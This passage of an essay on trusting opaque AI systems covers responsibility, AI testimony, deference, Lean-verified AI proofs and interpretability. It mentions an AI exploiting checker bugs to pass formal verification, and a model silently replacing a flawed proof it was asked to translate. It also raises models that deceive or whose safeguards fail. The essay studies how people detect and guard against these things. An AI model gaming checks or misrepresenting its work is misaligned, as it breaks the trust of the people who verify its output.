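4. Scientists may use an instrument they don't understand if they can trust somebody who does understand it and answers for it.
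5. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it.
6. So scientists who depend on such a system have nobody to trust for this part of their work, and their reliance on it is blind.

On this view, people who cross a bridge trust the engineers and builders. Trust also covers more than competence. For example, scientists have to decide whether it is worse to miss a poisonous compound or to reject a harmless one, and their colleagues trust them to decide acceptably. Koskinen points out that how an instrument works also involves decisions of this kind. In a trained network, there may be some that no person made.

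She illustrates the danger with a sticker that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. To a person it looks like a jumble of bright colours, but classifiers label any picture containing it a toaster. The reason isn't entirely clear. A scientist would notice if her software labelled a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake.

One possible response is to treat the scientist and her software as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for both. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that people don't monitor their own memory as they use it, so they needn't monitor a tool that has become part of their thinking. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life. Historians don't accept a recollection as evidence just because somebody sincerely has it. A scientific claim needs a public justification, which need not resemble what went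 on in the scientist's head. If she relies on an opaque system, she may have nothing to offer except a rough reconstruction of how it reached its output. Koskinen doesn't object to a scientist getting a hypothesis from an opaque system and then confirming it by other means.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. He argues that to rely on an opaque system, scientists need compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context where they use it, and researchers they can trust to have tested it properly, but they don't need to trust the system itself.

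Ortmann's condition about the researchers again requires some trust, but in different people. Biologists don't need anyone to understand the network, as long as they can trust the organisers of the blind tests to have kept the answers secret and scored the entries fairly. The organisers can answer for both. Where good tests exist, this seems to answer most of Koskinen's argument. It is a weaker answer for proteins unlike those in the tests, because the organisers can't vouch for results they never examined.

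Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects to the premise that taking responsibility requires full understanding. He thinks developers can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, though they can't follow what goes on in his brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would let companies disown their products' mistakes on the ground that nobody understands the products.

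The example of the child does not fully support Peters's argument. His parents may have to pay for a window he breaks, but that gives nobody a reason to believe what he says. Similarly, someone can be liable for a system's mistakes without being able to vouch for its answers. The example of the scientist is better, because her colleagues do accept her conclusions and rely on training, replication and review to catch her errors. Peters argues that developers can put similar checks around a model.

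He also says that scientists' reasons are often rationalisations, and that software can produce similar accounts of a model's output. He overlooks a difference that favours Koskinen. If a biologist gives reasons for her conclusion, her colleagues can weigh them against the evidence, and good reasons support the conclusion even if they aren't what led her to it. A list of the inputs that most affected a model's output could be accurate without giving anyone a reason to think the output is true.

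Peters is right that Koskinen's title claims too much. Many models that scientists use, such as linear regression and decision trees, are transparent, and simple models often do as well as complex ones on well-organised data. Peters concedes that the checks on developers may not yet match those on scientists. He wants developers and scientists to agree on how to test and audit each system and to publish the choices that went into it. Koskinen could accept all of this as an improvement, but she would still want to know who is accountable for whatever the audits fail to cover.

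### Whether a system can pass on knowledge it lacks

A doctor can come to know that a patient is allergic to penicillin because a colleague tells her, without checking for herself. Philosophers call this testimony. On a traditional view, a speaker can pass on knowledge this way only if they have it themselves. Many philosophers doubt that an AI system believes anything, and a system without beliefs has no knowledge in the usual sense. If the traditional view is right, such a system apparently has no knowledge to pass on.

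Baggio, in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, examines the principles behind this worry. The name comes from logic. Closure principles describe how knowledge carries forward, so that someone who knows the premises of a valid argument and draws the conclusion from them knows the conclusion too. Counter-closure principles run backwards, from the knowledge a person ends up with to what its source must have been like. For testimony, such a principle might read:

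- If H comes to know that p simply by taking S's word for it, then S knows that p.

If an AI system knows nothing, it follows that nobody can come to know anything simply by taking its word.

The principle is attractive but probably false as it stands. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagined a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because that is her job. She doesn't believe what she tells her pupils about human ancestors, so she doesn't know it, yet the pupils seem to learn it from her. The version for inference has a similar problem. A lecturer counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has miscounted, and there are 52. He still knows he has enough handouts, although he inferred it from something false.

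A defender could point out that the teacher's lesson goes back to biologists who do know. The same point would apply to a chatbot that repeats a fact from a textbook. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, describes language models as reliable transmitters of information that other people have already justified. But the point would not apply to the score of 68, because nobody had worked out this patient's risk before the software did.

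For the score, the better reply is that the doctor can treat it as evidence and doesn't have to take anyone's word. A nurse can learn a child's temperature from a thermometer in this way, even though the thermometer knows nothing. Counter-closure for testimony doesn't apply to evidence of this kind. But someone who treats an output as evidence also needs evidence that the system is reliable. Some philosophers think that a tourist may believe a passer-by's directions unless something seems wrong, without first collecting evidence that passers-by are honest, but nobody thinks this about an unfamiliar gauge. A person who asks a chatbot a question in ordinary English and gets a fluent answer may easily trust it as she would a passer-by, when she needs the kind of evidence she would want about a gauge.

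On another account of testimony, the speaker gives an assurance. A colleague who reports an allergy takes responsibility for the truth of the report, and the doctor can blame him if he made it up. No current AI system can give an assurance in this sense, though a company could give one on its behalf. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong, 2026) defends a notion of testimony that isn't modelled on human beings, and reports that the philosopher Ori Freiman places AI testimony between human testimony and the output of ordinary devices. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the dispute over whether AI systems have justified beliefs or mean to communicate anything, and holds that a system can give justified outputs without understanding or intention if it reliably tracks the truth.

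Whether we call the system's answer testimony or an instrument reading matters less than whether the user has good evidence that the system is right about questions like hers. The choice of term does not make that evidence any better or worse. Understanding may be harder to pass on than facts, and Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, asks whether people can get it from a speaker who has none.

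### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even if a user accepts that a system is more accurate than she is, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Lange (2025) compares two policies in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Under what he calls AI Preemptionism, the system's answer replaces her own reasons for and against a claim. This extends a view that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski and others hold about human authorities. Under the total evidence view, which Lange prefers, she adds the system's answer to her own reasons.

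The main argument for replacement is about track records. If the system is right more often than the user, she will get the most right answers by always adopting its answer, and any compromise will cost her some. A simple case shows how far this is true. Suppose a user and an AI system answer 1,000 yes/no questions. The user is right 70% of the time and the system 90%, and their errors are independent, meaning that the system is no more likely to be wrong when the user is. Then:

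- Both are right on 0.7 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 630 questions.
- Only the AI is right on 0.3 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 270.
- Only the user is right on 0.7 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 70.
- Both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 30.

The user and the AI disagree on 340 questions, and the AI is right about 270 of these, or 79%. If the user always adopts the AI's answer, she gets 900 questions right in total. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets 800. So the track-record argument is correct about which answer to choose.

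A user who replaces her own judgment with the system's will have the wrong level of confidence in its answers. She and the system agree on 660 questions and are right about 630 of these, or 95%. If she ignores her own opinion, she will be 90% confident every time, which is too low when she would have agreed with the system and too high when she would have disagreed. This can change what she ought to do. Suppose a treatment is worth its side effects only when the diagnosis is at least 85% likely. A doctor should then give it when she and the system agree, and order another test when they don't. A doctor who had replaced her judgment with the system's would give the treatment in both cases.

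Sometimes the user should override the system. Suppose that on a few questions she has noticed something important that the system has missed, and she answers about 97% of them correctly, while the system still answers about 90% correctly. If their errors are independent, she is right about 78% of the time when they disagree on one of these questions. The general rule in such cases is to go with whoever is more accurate on that sort of question, but to use it she has to recognise the questions on which she does better.

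In practice, errors are rarely independent. A system trained on scans that doctors labelled may have learned the doctors' mistakes, and an unusual patient can mislead both the doctors and the system. The next table keeps the user's accuracy at 70% and the AI's at 90%, but has them make mistakes together more often.

| Both wrong, per 1,000 questions | Disagreements | AI right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
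|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (independent errors) | 340 | 79% | 95% |
| 60 | 280 | 86% | 92% |
| 100 (the user makes every error the AI makes) | 200 | 100% | 87.5% |

As the user and the AI share more errors, their agreement becomes less reassuring. In the last row, an answer they agree on is more likely to be wrong than the AI's answers are on average, because the user agrees with the AI on every question it gets wrong. When she disagrees with it in that row, the AI is always right. So a user cannot tell how strongly her agreement supports an answer unless somebody has measured how often she and the system make the same errors. Separate accuracy figures for each of them don't show this. If she sees the system's answer before she forms her own, her agreement is even weaker evidence.

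Lange objects to replacement because an authority may have missed something the user knows, and he thinks a system with an impressive record will encourage people to assume that it has already considered everything. He also argues that people can get stuck with a bad authority, and that an AI system gives fewer signs of trouble than a person does because it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt. He adds that a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output is left with no reasons that concern the patient, and that constant deference may weaken her skills.

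He proposes that users should defer to a system with a demonstrated advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

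This is sensible advice, but it is closer to replacement than the name "total evidence" suggests, because the user adopts the system's answer when none of the conditions holds. The calculation shows that her own view should still affect her confidence, even when it doesn't change the answer.

The condition about independent reasons is also the hardest to apply to an opaque system. The doctor may know that her patient takes a drug that slows the pulse, but she can't tell whether the score of 68 already accounts for it. She therefore risks counting the drug twice if she raises her estimate and ignoring it if she leaves the score alone. A list of the system's inputs would help, and a hospital could provide one without explaining how the model combines them. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard for an authority, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

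### What knowledge requires

These arguments stem from a disagreement about whether a person needs more than a reliable source to know something. Hila holds that only justification by reasons people can reflect on produces knowledge, and that reliability is a way of passing that knowledge on. Koskinen wants accountable people at every point where scientists depend on work they can't check. Ortmann asks for evidence of reliability that people have gathered honestly. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* allows that science can know things that are opaque to every human being.

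A strict demand for reasons is hard to defend because, as Hardwig's example of the physicists shows, it would deprive most experts of most of what they know. Hila avoids this problem by allowing the reasons to be spread across a community. But a doctor who has seen good test results does have a reason to believe the score. The results are public, so she can examine them and ask who produced them, though they contain nothing about this particular patient. The narrower disagreement is whether evidence that a system is usually right about such patients can give her knowledge about this one.

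A good record probably does give the user knowledge in common cases that have been thoroughly tested, because people would otherwise have to give up much of what they seem to know from laboratories and instruments. The critics are more convincing about a single prediction that nobody can check before it is too late, particularly if the patient is unusual. In that case the doctor has good odds of being right, but she would be wise to keep looking for other evidence, which she could reasonably stop doing if she knew the prediction was correct.

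The critics would also disagree about an opaque system whose answers people could check independently. Such a check should satisfy Schmidt and colleagues, since the user would be less likely to accept a false answer. It should satisfy Koskinen too, if people she could trust had built the checker and understood it. Someone who thinks knowledge requires understanding the reasons would still object, because the user could be certain that the answer was right without knowing why.

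## Computer-checked proofs that no person understands

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. To factor 8,051 by hand, a person has to try one prime number after another, but if an opaque program answers "83 and 97", a single multiplication confirms it. People could perhaps check answers from other opaque sources in the same way, without knowing how the source found them. The best support for this idea comes from mathematics, where computers can check every step of a proof. In November 2026, computers confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in the subject, although no person yet understood the proof.

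### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof includes every step, even those that a proof on paper would leave readers to fill in. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer.

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and would say only that they were 99% sure of it. Because of that remaining doubt, Hales led a project to write a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years. AI systems have since made such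 proofs much faster to produce. In 2026 Anthropic's AI systems took 11 days to write a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Mathematicians mostly do this work in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. For example, someone might want to prove in Lean that every multiple of 4 is even. She first writes that if n = 4k for some whole number k, then n = 2j for some whole number j. Her proof has to supply a j and show that it works. She supplies 2k, and the rules of arithmetic lead from n = 4k to n = 2 × (2k). She can leave small steps to programs that search for them. Lean then expands everything into an explicit proof and passes it to the kernel, a small piece of code that checks whether each step follows by one of a fixed set of rules. If she had supplied 3k, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

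The search programs are large and may have bugs, and the AI models that now write much of the code make many mistakes. But a kernel that works properly will reject any invalid step. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this combination of a small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs a natural fit for mathematics done with AI. A reader who accepts a theorem on this basis relies on the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the theorem, including the definitions of its terms, but not on whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

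The axioms are easy to inspect because Lean can list those behind any theorem. Three are standard: a version of the axiom of choice and two technical rules about when things count as equal. A reader would therefore notice if a proof had assumed its own conclusion or used the keyword "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof through.

Checking the wording of a theorem is harder, because no program can determine what people meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He writes in Lean that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of error does little harm, since nobody will manage to prove the statement. An error that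 makes a theorem too easy to prove is worse. If someone accidentally required n to be both greater than 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a very short proof of whatever conclusion followed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to other values of s in a standard way. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the real part of s is exactly 1/2 at every other zero. If he was right, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is about as accurate as it could be.

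Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from the four-page note that Alpöge published on 20 November. Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument by Stepanov, which settles a counterpart of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses the fact that a polynomial can be zero several times over at the same point. Mathematicians can detect this with derivatives, which whole numbers do not have.

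Alpöge had ideas for a substitute in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a realistic version of it. Claude then proposed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which partly serves the purpose that repeated zeros serve in Stepanov's method. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has √X links, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand links. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him admitting that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and Techno-Science (2026) reports that he does not yet understand all the arguments.

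Alpöge published no conventional paper, but released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Mint and others also reported more than 250,000 pages, apparently of explanation in English, but he said on 23 November that this figure was a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he conceded that the Lean was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and expected that much of it would turn out to be unnecessary. Unnecessary lines make a proof harder to read without making it less valid.

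On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Volunteers had spent a day applying four tests that Buzzard had published the week before. The tests checked whether the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that statement rather than a different one, and whether the proof was valid.

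They had little trouble with the wording. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In ordinary language, the claim is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The claim excludes 1 because every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one for the zeta function at 1, where it normally has none. Loeffler and Stoll's project also used the same definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether the proof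 led to other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

Few big theorems are this easy to read in Lean. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To understand the statement alone, a reader would need about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the crucial ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as a group missing from the list, but it does not rule out a definition so loose that the theorem becomes easier to prove.

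A proof file could also display the right theorem while its code proved a different one, for instance if the code changed the meaning of a symbol somewhere in its 17 million lines. The volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the theorem's statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Sutherland found that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also rebuilt the project on an isolated machine, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all of the more than 61.5 billion bytes matched the original. His checks also cover a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

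Some people still worried that an AI system trained to get proofs past Lean might find and exploit a bug. The worry is reasonable because Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, and Lean source files can contain malicious code. To deal with the risk of malicious code, the volunteers exported the raw proof as plain data and checked that. They used Lean's official kernel and several checkers other people had written in different programming languages. One of these, nanoda, took about 28 minutes.

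Agreement between checkers is weaker evidence if they share a fault. Separate programmers seldom make the same coding error, but a flaw in Lean's logic could affect every checker that follows it. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory is sound, but a contradiction in set theory would undermine most of mathematics anyway.

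Hardly anyone who now believes the theorem has run these checks. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he finished only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most mathematicians therefore trust the people who did the checking. This is close to what Ortmann proposed for AlphaFold, where biologists trust the testers without having to trust the network. It also partly meets Koskinen's demand for accountable people, since the checkers can answer for their code and anyone with a big enough computer can repeat their work.

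By early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from before AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). The mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft exposition, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports, but nobody has published a complete account that people can read.

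### The four-colour theorem and "Simon says"

Philosophers were arguing about proofs of this kind decades before AI could write them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer took about 1,200 hours to check. Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians can survey an ordinary proof, meaning they can go through all of it and see that it works, but nobody could do this for the computer's part. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem, but he thought people accepted it partly on experimental evidence, because a computer had run and given a certain result.

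Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then begins to announce that some proofs are too long to include but that he has verified them himself. His prestige is so great that the others accept these results, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised justification in Martian mathematics. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had much the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

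If Alpöge had announced only that Claude had proved the hypothesis, mathematicians, like the Martians, would have had to take its word. The Lean files meant that they didn't have to trust Claude. They still had to trust the checkers, so Tymoczko's point applies, though less strongly. In one respect the Riemann proof is further from a traditional proof than Appel and Haken's, which Tymoczko criticised, because people could follow the plan of that earlier proof and left only the casework to the machine.

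The checking, however, is much better than it was in 1976. Appel and Haken used programs written for one problem, while people use Lean's kernel every day on unrelated proofs. According to Lean (2026), more than 9,000 software projects depend on Lean, and disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. Mathematicians have since produced a formal proof of the four-colour theorem too. It removed most of the doubt about the original programs, but it is no easier for a person to survey.

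Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. This seems right, at least when the question is whether the theorem is true. Human checking also depends on fallible memory and attention, and sometimes hardly anyone can do it. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm it. Belief in the Riemann hypothesis now depends partly on evidence about machines, as Tymoczko would have said, but that evidence is stronger than the reports of twelve referees who were 99% sure, and it makes believers very unlikely to be right by luck.

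Mathematicians can use the theorem straight away without understanding why it is true, although many are now trying to understand it. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted before the verification that a correct proof would confirm many results that people had proved only by assuming the hypothesis.

### When the written proof differs from the checked one

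Most people who want to follow an AI system's proof will read a version in ordinary mathematical prose, if there is one. They may assume that the Lean check covers this version as well. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that it need not. They start with this theorem:

- Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The theorem is true, but they wrote a bad proof of it. The proof treats −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, so it factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Its next step is that both factors are at least zero when x ≥ −1. The factorisation is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The next step is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

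They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The argument used a false factorisation, but the model returned a correct proof based on the correct one, p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is at least zero when x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows. Lean accepted this proof. But someone who saw only the written argument and was told that it had passed Lean would have believed the false factorisation.

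Bastounis and colleagues explain how this happens. The AI system starts with a formal statement of the theorem and a written proof as a guide. It writes Lean code and revises it until Lean accepts the code. Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem, so the system can succeed by translating the written proof, repairing it or replacing it. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation will never compile, so the system can succeed only by repairing or replacing the proof.

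Their main example is a proof that OpenAI released on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI argues that it can, at least when an outside force acts on the fluid, and published Lean code with its paper.

Lemma 8.6 in the paper concerns a function F of two variables and an operation that undoes a certain derivative of F. The result can be rougher than F, so controlling m derivatives of the result requires controlling more than m derivatives of F. According to the paper, m + 4 are enough. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it requires m + 5 for the same kind of conclusion.

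The difference comes from how each argument adds up infinitely many waves. Undoing the derivative can make a wave of frequency k larger by a factor of about k, and taking m derivatives of the result contributes a further factor of kᵐ. Control of m + 4 derivatives of F shrinks the wave by kᵐ⁺⁴. This leaves

k × kᵐ / kᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/k³

In two dimensions there are roughly k waves near frequency k, and they contribute about 1/k² in total. The sum over all frequencies is therefore finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and adds up terms of size 1/k⁴, so its sum converges faster. The bound in the paper appears to be correct, but the Lean theorem does not establish it.

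Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a later estimate, where the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but referees still need to check the paper.

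They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in every case. This rules out a method that works for every text, but people can still compare two particular proofs. GPT-6 Astra took less than four minutes to point out the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 when they asked about it. Being sure that a paper of more than a hundred pages contains no further mismatches is much harder, and if the Lean were translated back into English, that translation would also have to be checked for faithfulness.

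Sometimes the Lean code does not cover a paper's main theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader could easily assume it did. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but fear that rushing it would cause lasting damage.

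### Questions without a certificate

All of this checking depended on Anthropic and OpenAI releasing their files. On 26 October OpenAI announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. Another of the Clay Institute's problems asks, in part, whether the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense. OpenAI says its model has proved that it does, but the company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. The caution is understandable, but until the proof is released, outsiders have nothing to check and must take OpenAI's word, as the Martians took Simon's. OpenAI's models may be no more opaque than the version of Claude that Alpöge used, but people can be confident in the Riemann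 result because they have its proof.

Even a system whose owner is completely open has to give people something to check. If Claude had answered only that the Riemann hypothesis was true, its answer would have been as hard to confirm as the doctor's 68. Computer scientists call the material that lets people check an answer a certificate. A certificate for a factorisation is the pair of factors, and a certificate for a theorem is a proof. Some claims have short certificates while closely related ones do not. If a program produces a school timetable for 30 rooms, a teacher can check it for clashes in an afternoon. But she can't confirm from this timetable alone the program's claim that 29 rooms would be too few.

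Outside mathematics, formal checking has been most useful for software. Microsoft first developed Lean to verify that programs work as intended. A program's specification raises the same difficulty as the wording of a theorem. Durán is probably right that formal verification would have found the fault in the Ariane 5 rocket's software, but only if the specification had included that rocket's flight path. Even a correct proof would have missed the fault if the specification had used Ariane 4's flight path instead.

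The doctor's question is even harder to settle by proof. A computer could prove that the network gives 68 for this patient's record, or perhaps that a faster breathing rate never lowers the score. Both would be theorems about the software, but she wants to know whether her patient will get worse before morning, which doesn't follow from any axioms. That depends on the patient's body, which no formal statement fully describes, and any prediction from the record also depends on whether the record is accurate.

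She can still check some opaque answers with tests. If the software suggested an infection, she could order a blood culture, and the result would be evidence whether or not she trusted the software. Biologists do the same when they determine in the laboratory a structure that AlphaFold has predicted. Such checks take time and are sometimes wrong, so they are weaker than a proof, but like a proof they don't require anyone to understand the system that produced the answer. A prediction about tonight is harder to check, because the doctor can fully confirm it only by waiting, and by then the warning is no longer useful.

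Probably only a small proportion of the questions people ask AI systems have answers that can be checked conclusively, though nobody seems to have counted. These questions include much of mathematics, programs with exact specifications, and puzzles whose solutions are easy to recognise. Most medical, legal and political answers can't be checked conclusively, because they depend on uncertain facts or on words such as "reasonable" that people interpret differently. People can often check part of such an answer. A lawyer can confirm that the cases in a brief exist and are quoted accurately, but this doesn't show that the argument is good, and she may trust it too much because everything she checked was correct.

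Checking can replace access to the source only for the exact claim that people have checked. Supporters of checking can reasonably hope to extend it, since AI systems now take days to write formal proofs that used to take years, and customers could demand certificates wherever they exist. Critics can answer that a certificate never covers whether the question was the right one or whether the formal statement matches the world, and that mistakes about patients usually arise there. No supplier can give the doctor a certificate for her 68. If the model's record and her own examination of the patient don't settle the matter, the remaining option is to find out what the model was responding to.

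## Looking inside the model to see how it reached its answer

The doctor wants to know what led the software to give her patient a 68. Interpretability researchers try to answer questions like hers by looking inside the trained model. If they succeed, AI systems will be opaque only temporarily, and people who rely on them today are roughly like doctors before X-rays.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues for looking inside models. He compares training a model to growing a plant, because engineers set the conditions and the structure emerges by itself. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would show developers whether a model tends to deceive people, how its safeguards fail and what it does badly. He said he would bet strongly on researchers having one within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed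 to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

Amodei's evidence was mostly the speed of recent progress. He said researchers could trace a language model's steps and pick out millions of concepts inside it, and that nobody could do either a year earlier. He also worried that models might become extremely powerful before the scan was ready. Amodei has a commercial interest, since he wants Anthropic to sell to industries that need explanations, but he gave dates that people can check.

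According to *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), Eric Horvitz and Robert West also worry about pace, arguing in a *Science* editorial that people are running out of time to keep AI intelligible, and that without sustained work we may depend on systems we can neither understand nor guide. Müller is more pessimistic, because he thinks experts could not explain a deeply opaque system even after research. Whether he is right about today's models depends on what researchers can find in them.

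### Probes and features

Researchers who want to explain a particular answer mostly study the model's activations, the numbers its units pass on while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, the activations change from one patient to the next.

The simplest tool is a probe, which tests whether the activations carry a given piece of information. The doctor might want to know whether the activations show that her patient takes a drug that slows the pulse. Researchers could record the activations of two units for many patients. If the units average 3.5 and 1.5 for patients on the drug, and 1.5 and 1.5 for everyone else, the difference between the groups is (2, 0), so only the first unit carries information about the drug. Real probes do much the same with thousands of units at once.

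Probes take little compute, but each one finds only the concept that somebody thought to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out that a probe can also find information that the model never uses. The network might represent the drug internally and still give the same score it would have given without that information.

Researchers found some units in early image models that each stood for one concept, including a car detector that used input from wheel detectors. But most units in language models respond to many unrelated things, so people cannot simply list one concept for each unit. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across several of them.

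For example, two units can hold three concepts if the patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart:

- pregnancy = (1, 0)
- headache = (−0.5, 0.87)
- fever = (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a concept, the network multiplies the activations by that concept's pattern and adds up the results. If the patient is pregnant and has neither of the other signs, the activations are (1, 0), and the test gives 1 for pregnancy and −0.5 for each of the other two. The test works well when few concepts are present at once. If all three are present, the patterns add up to (0, 0), and the network can't distinguish this patient from one with none of them. The first unit is part of all three patterns, so nobody could work out what it represents by watching it alone.

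Sparse autoencoders try to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

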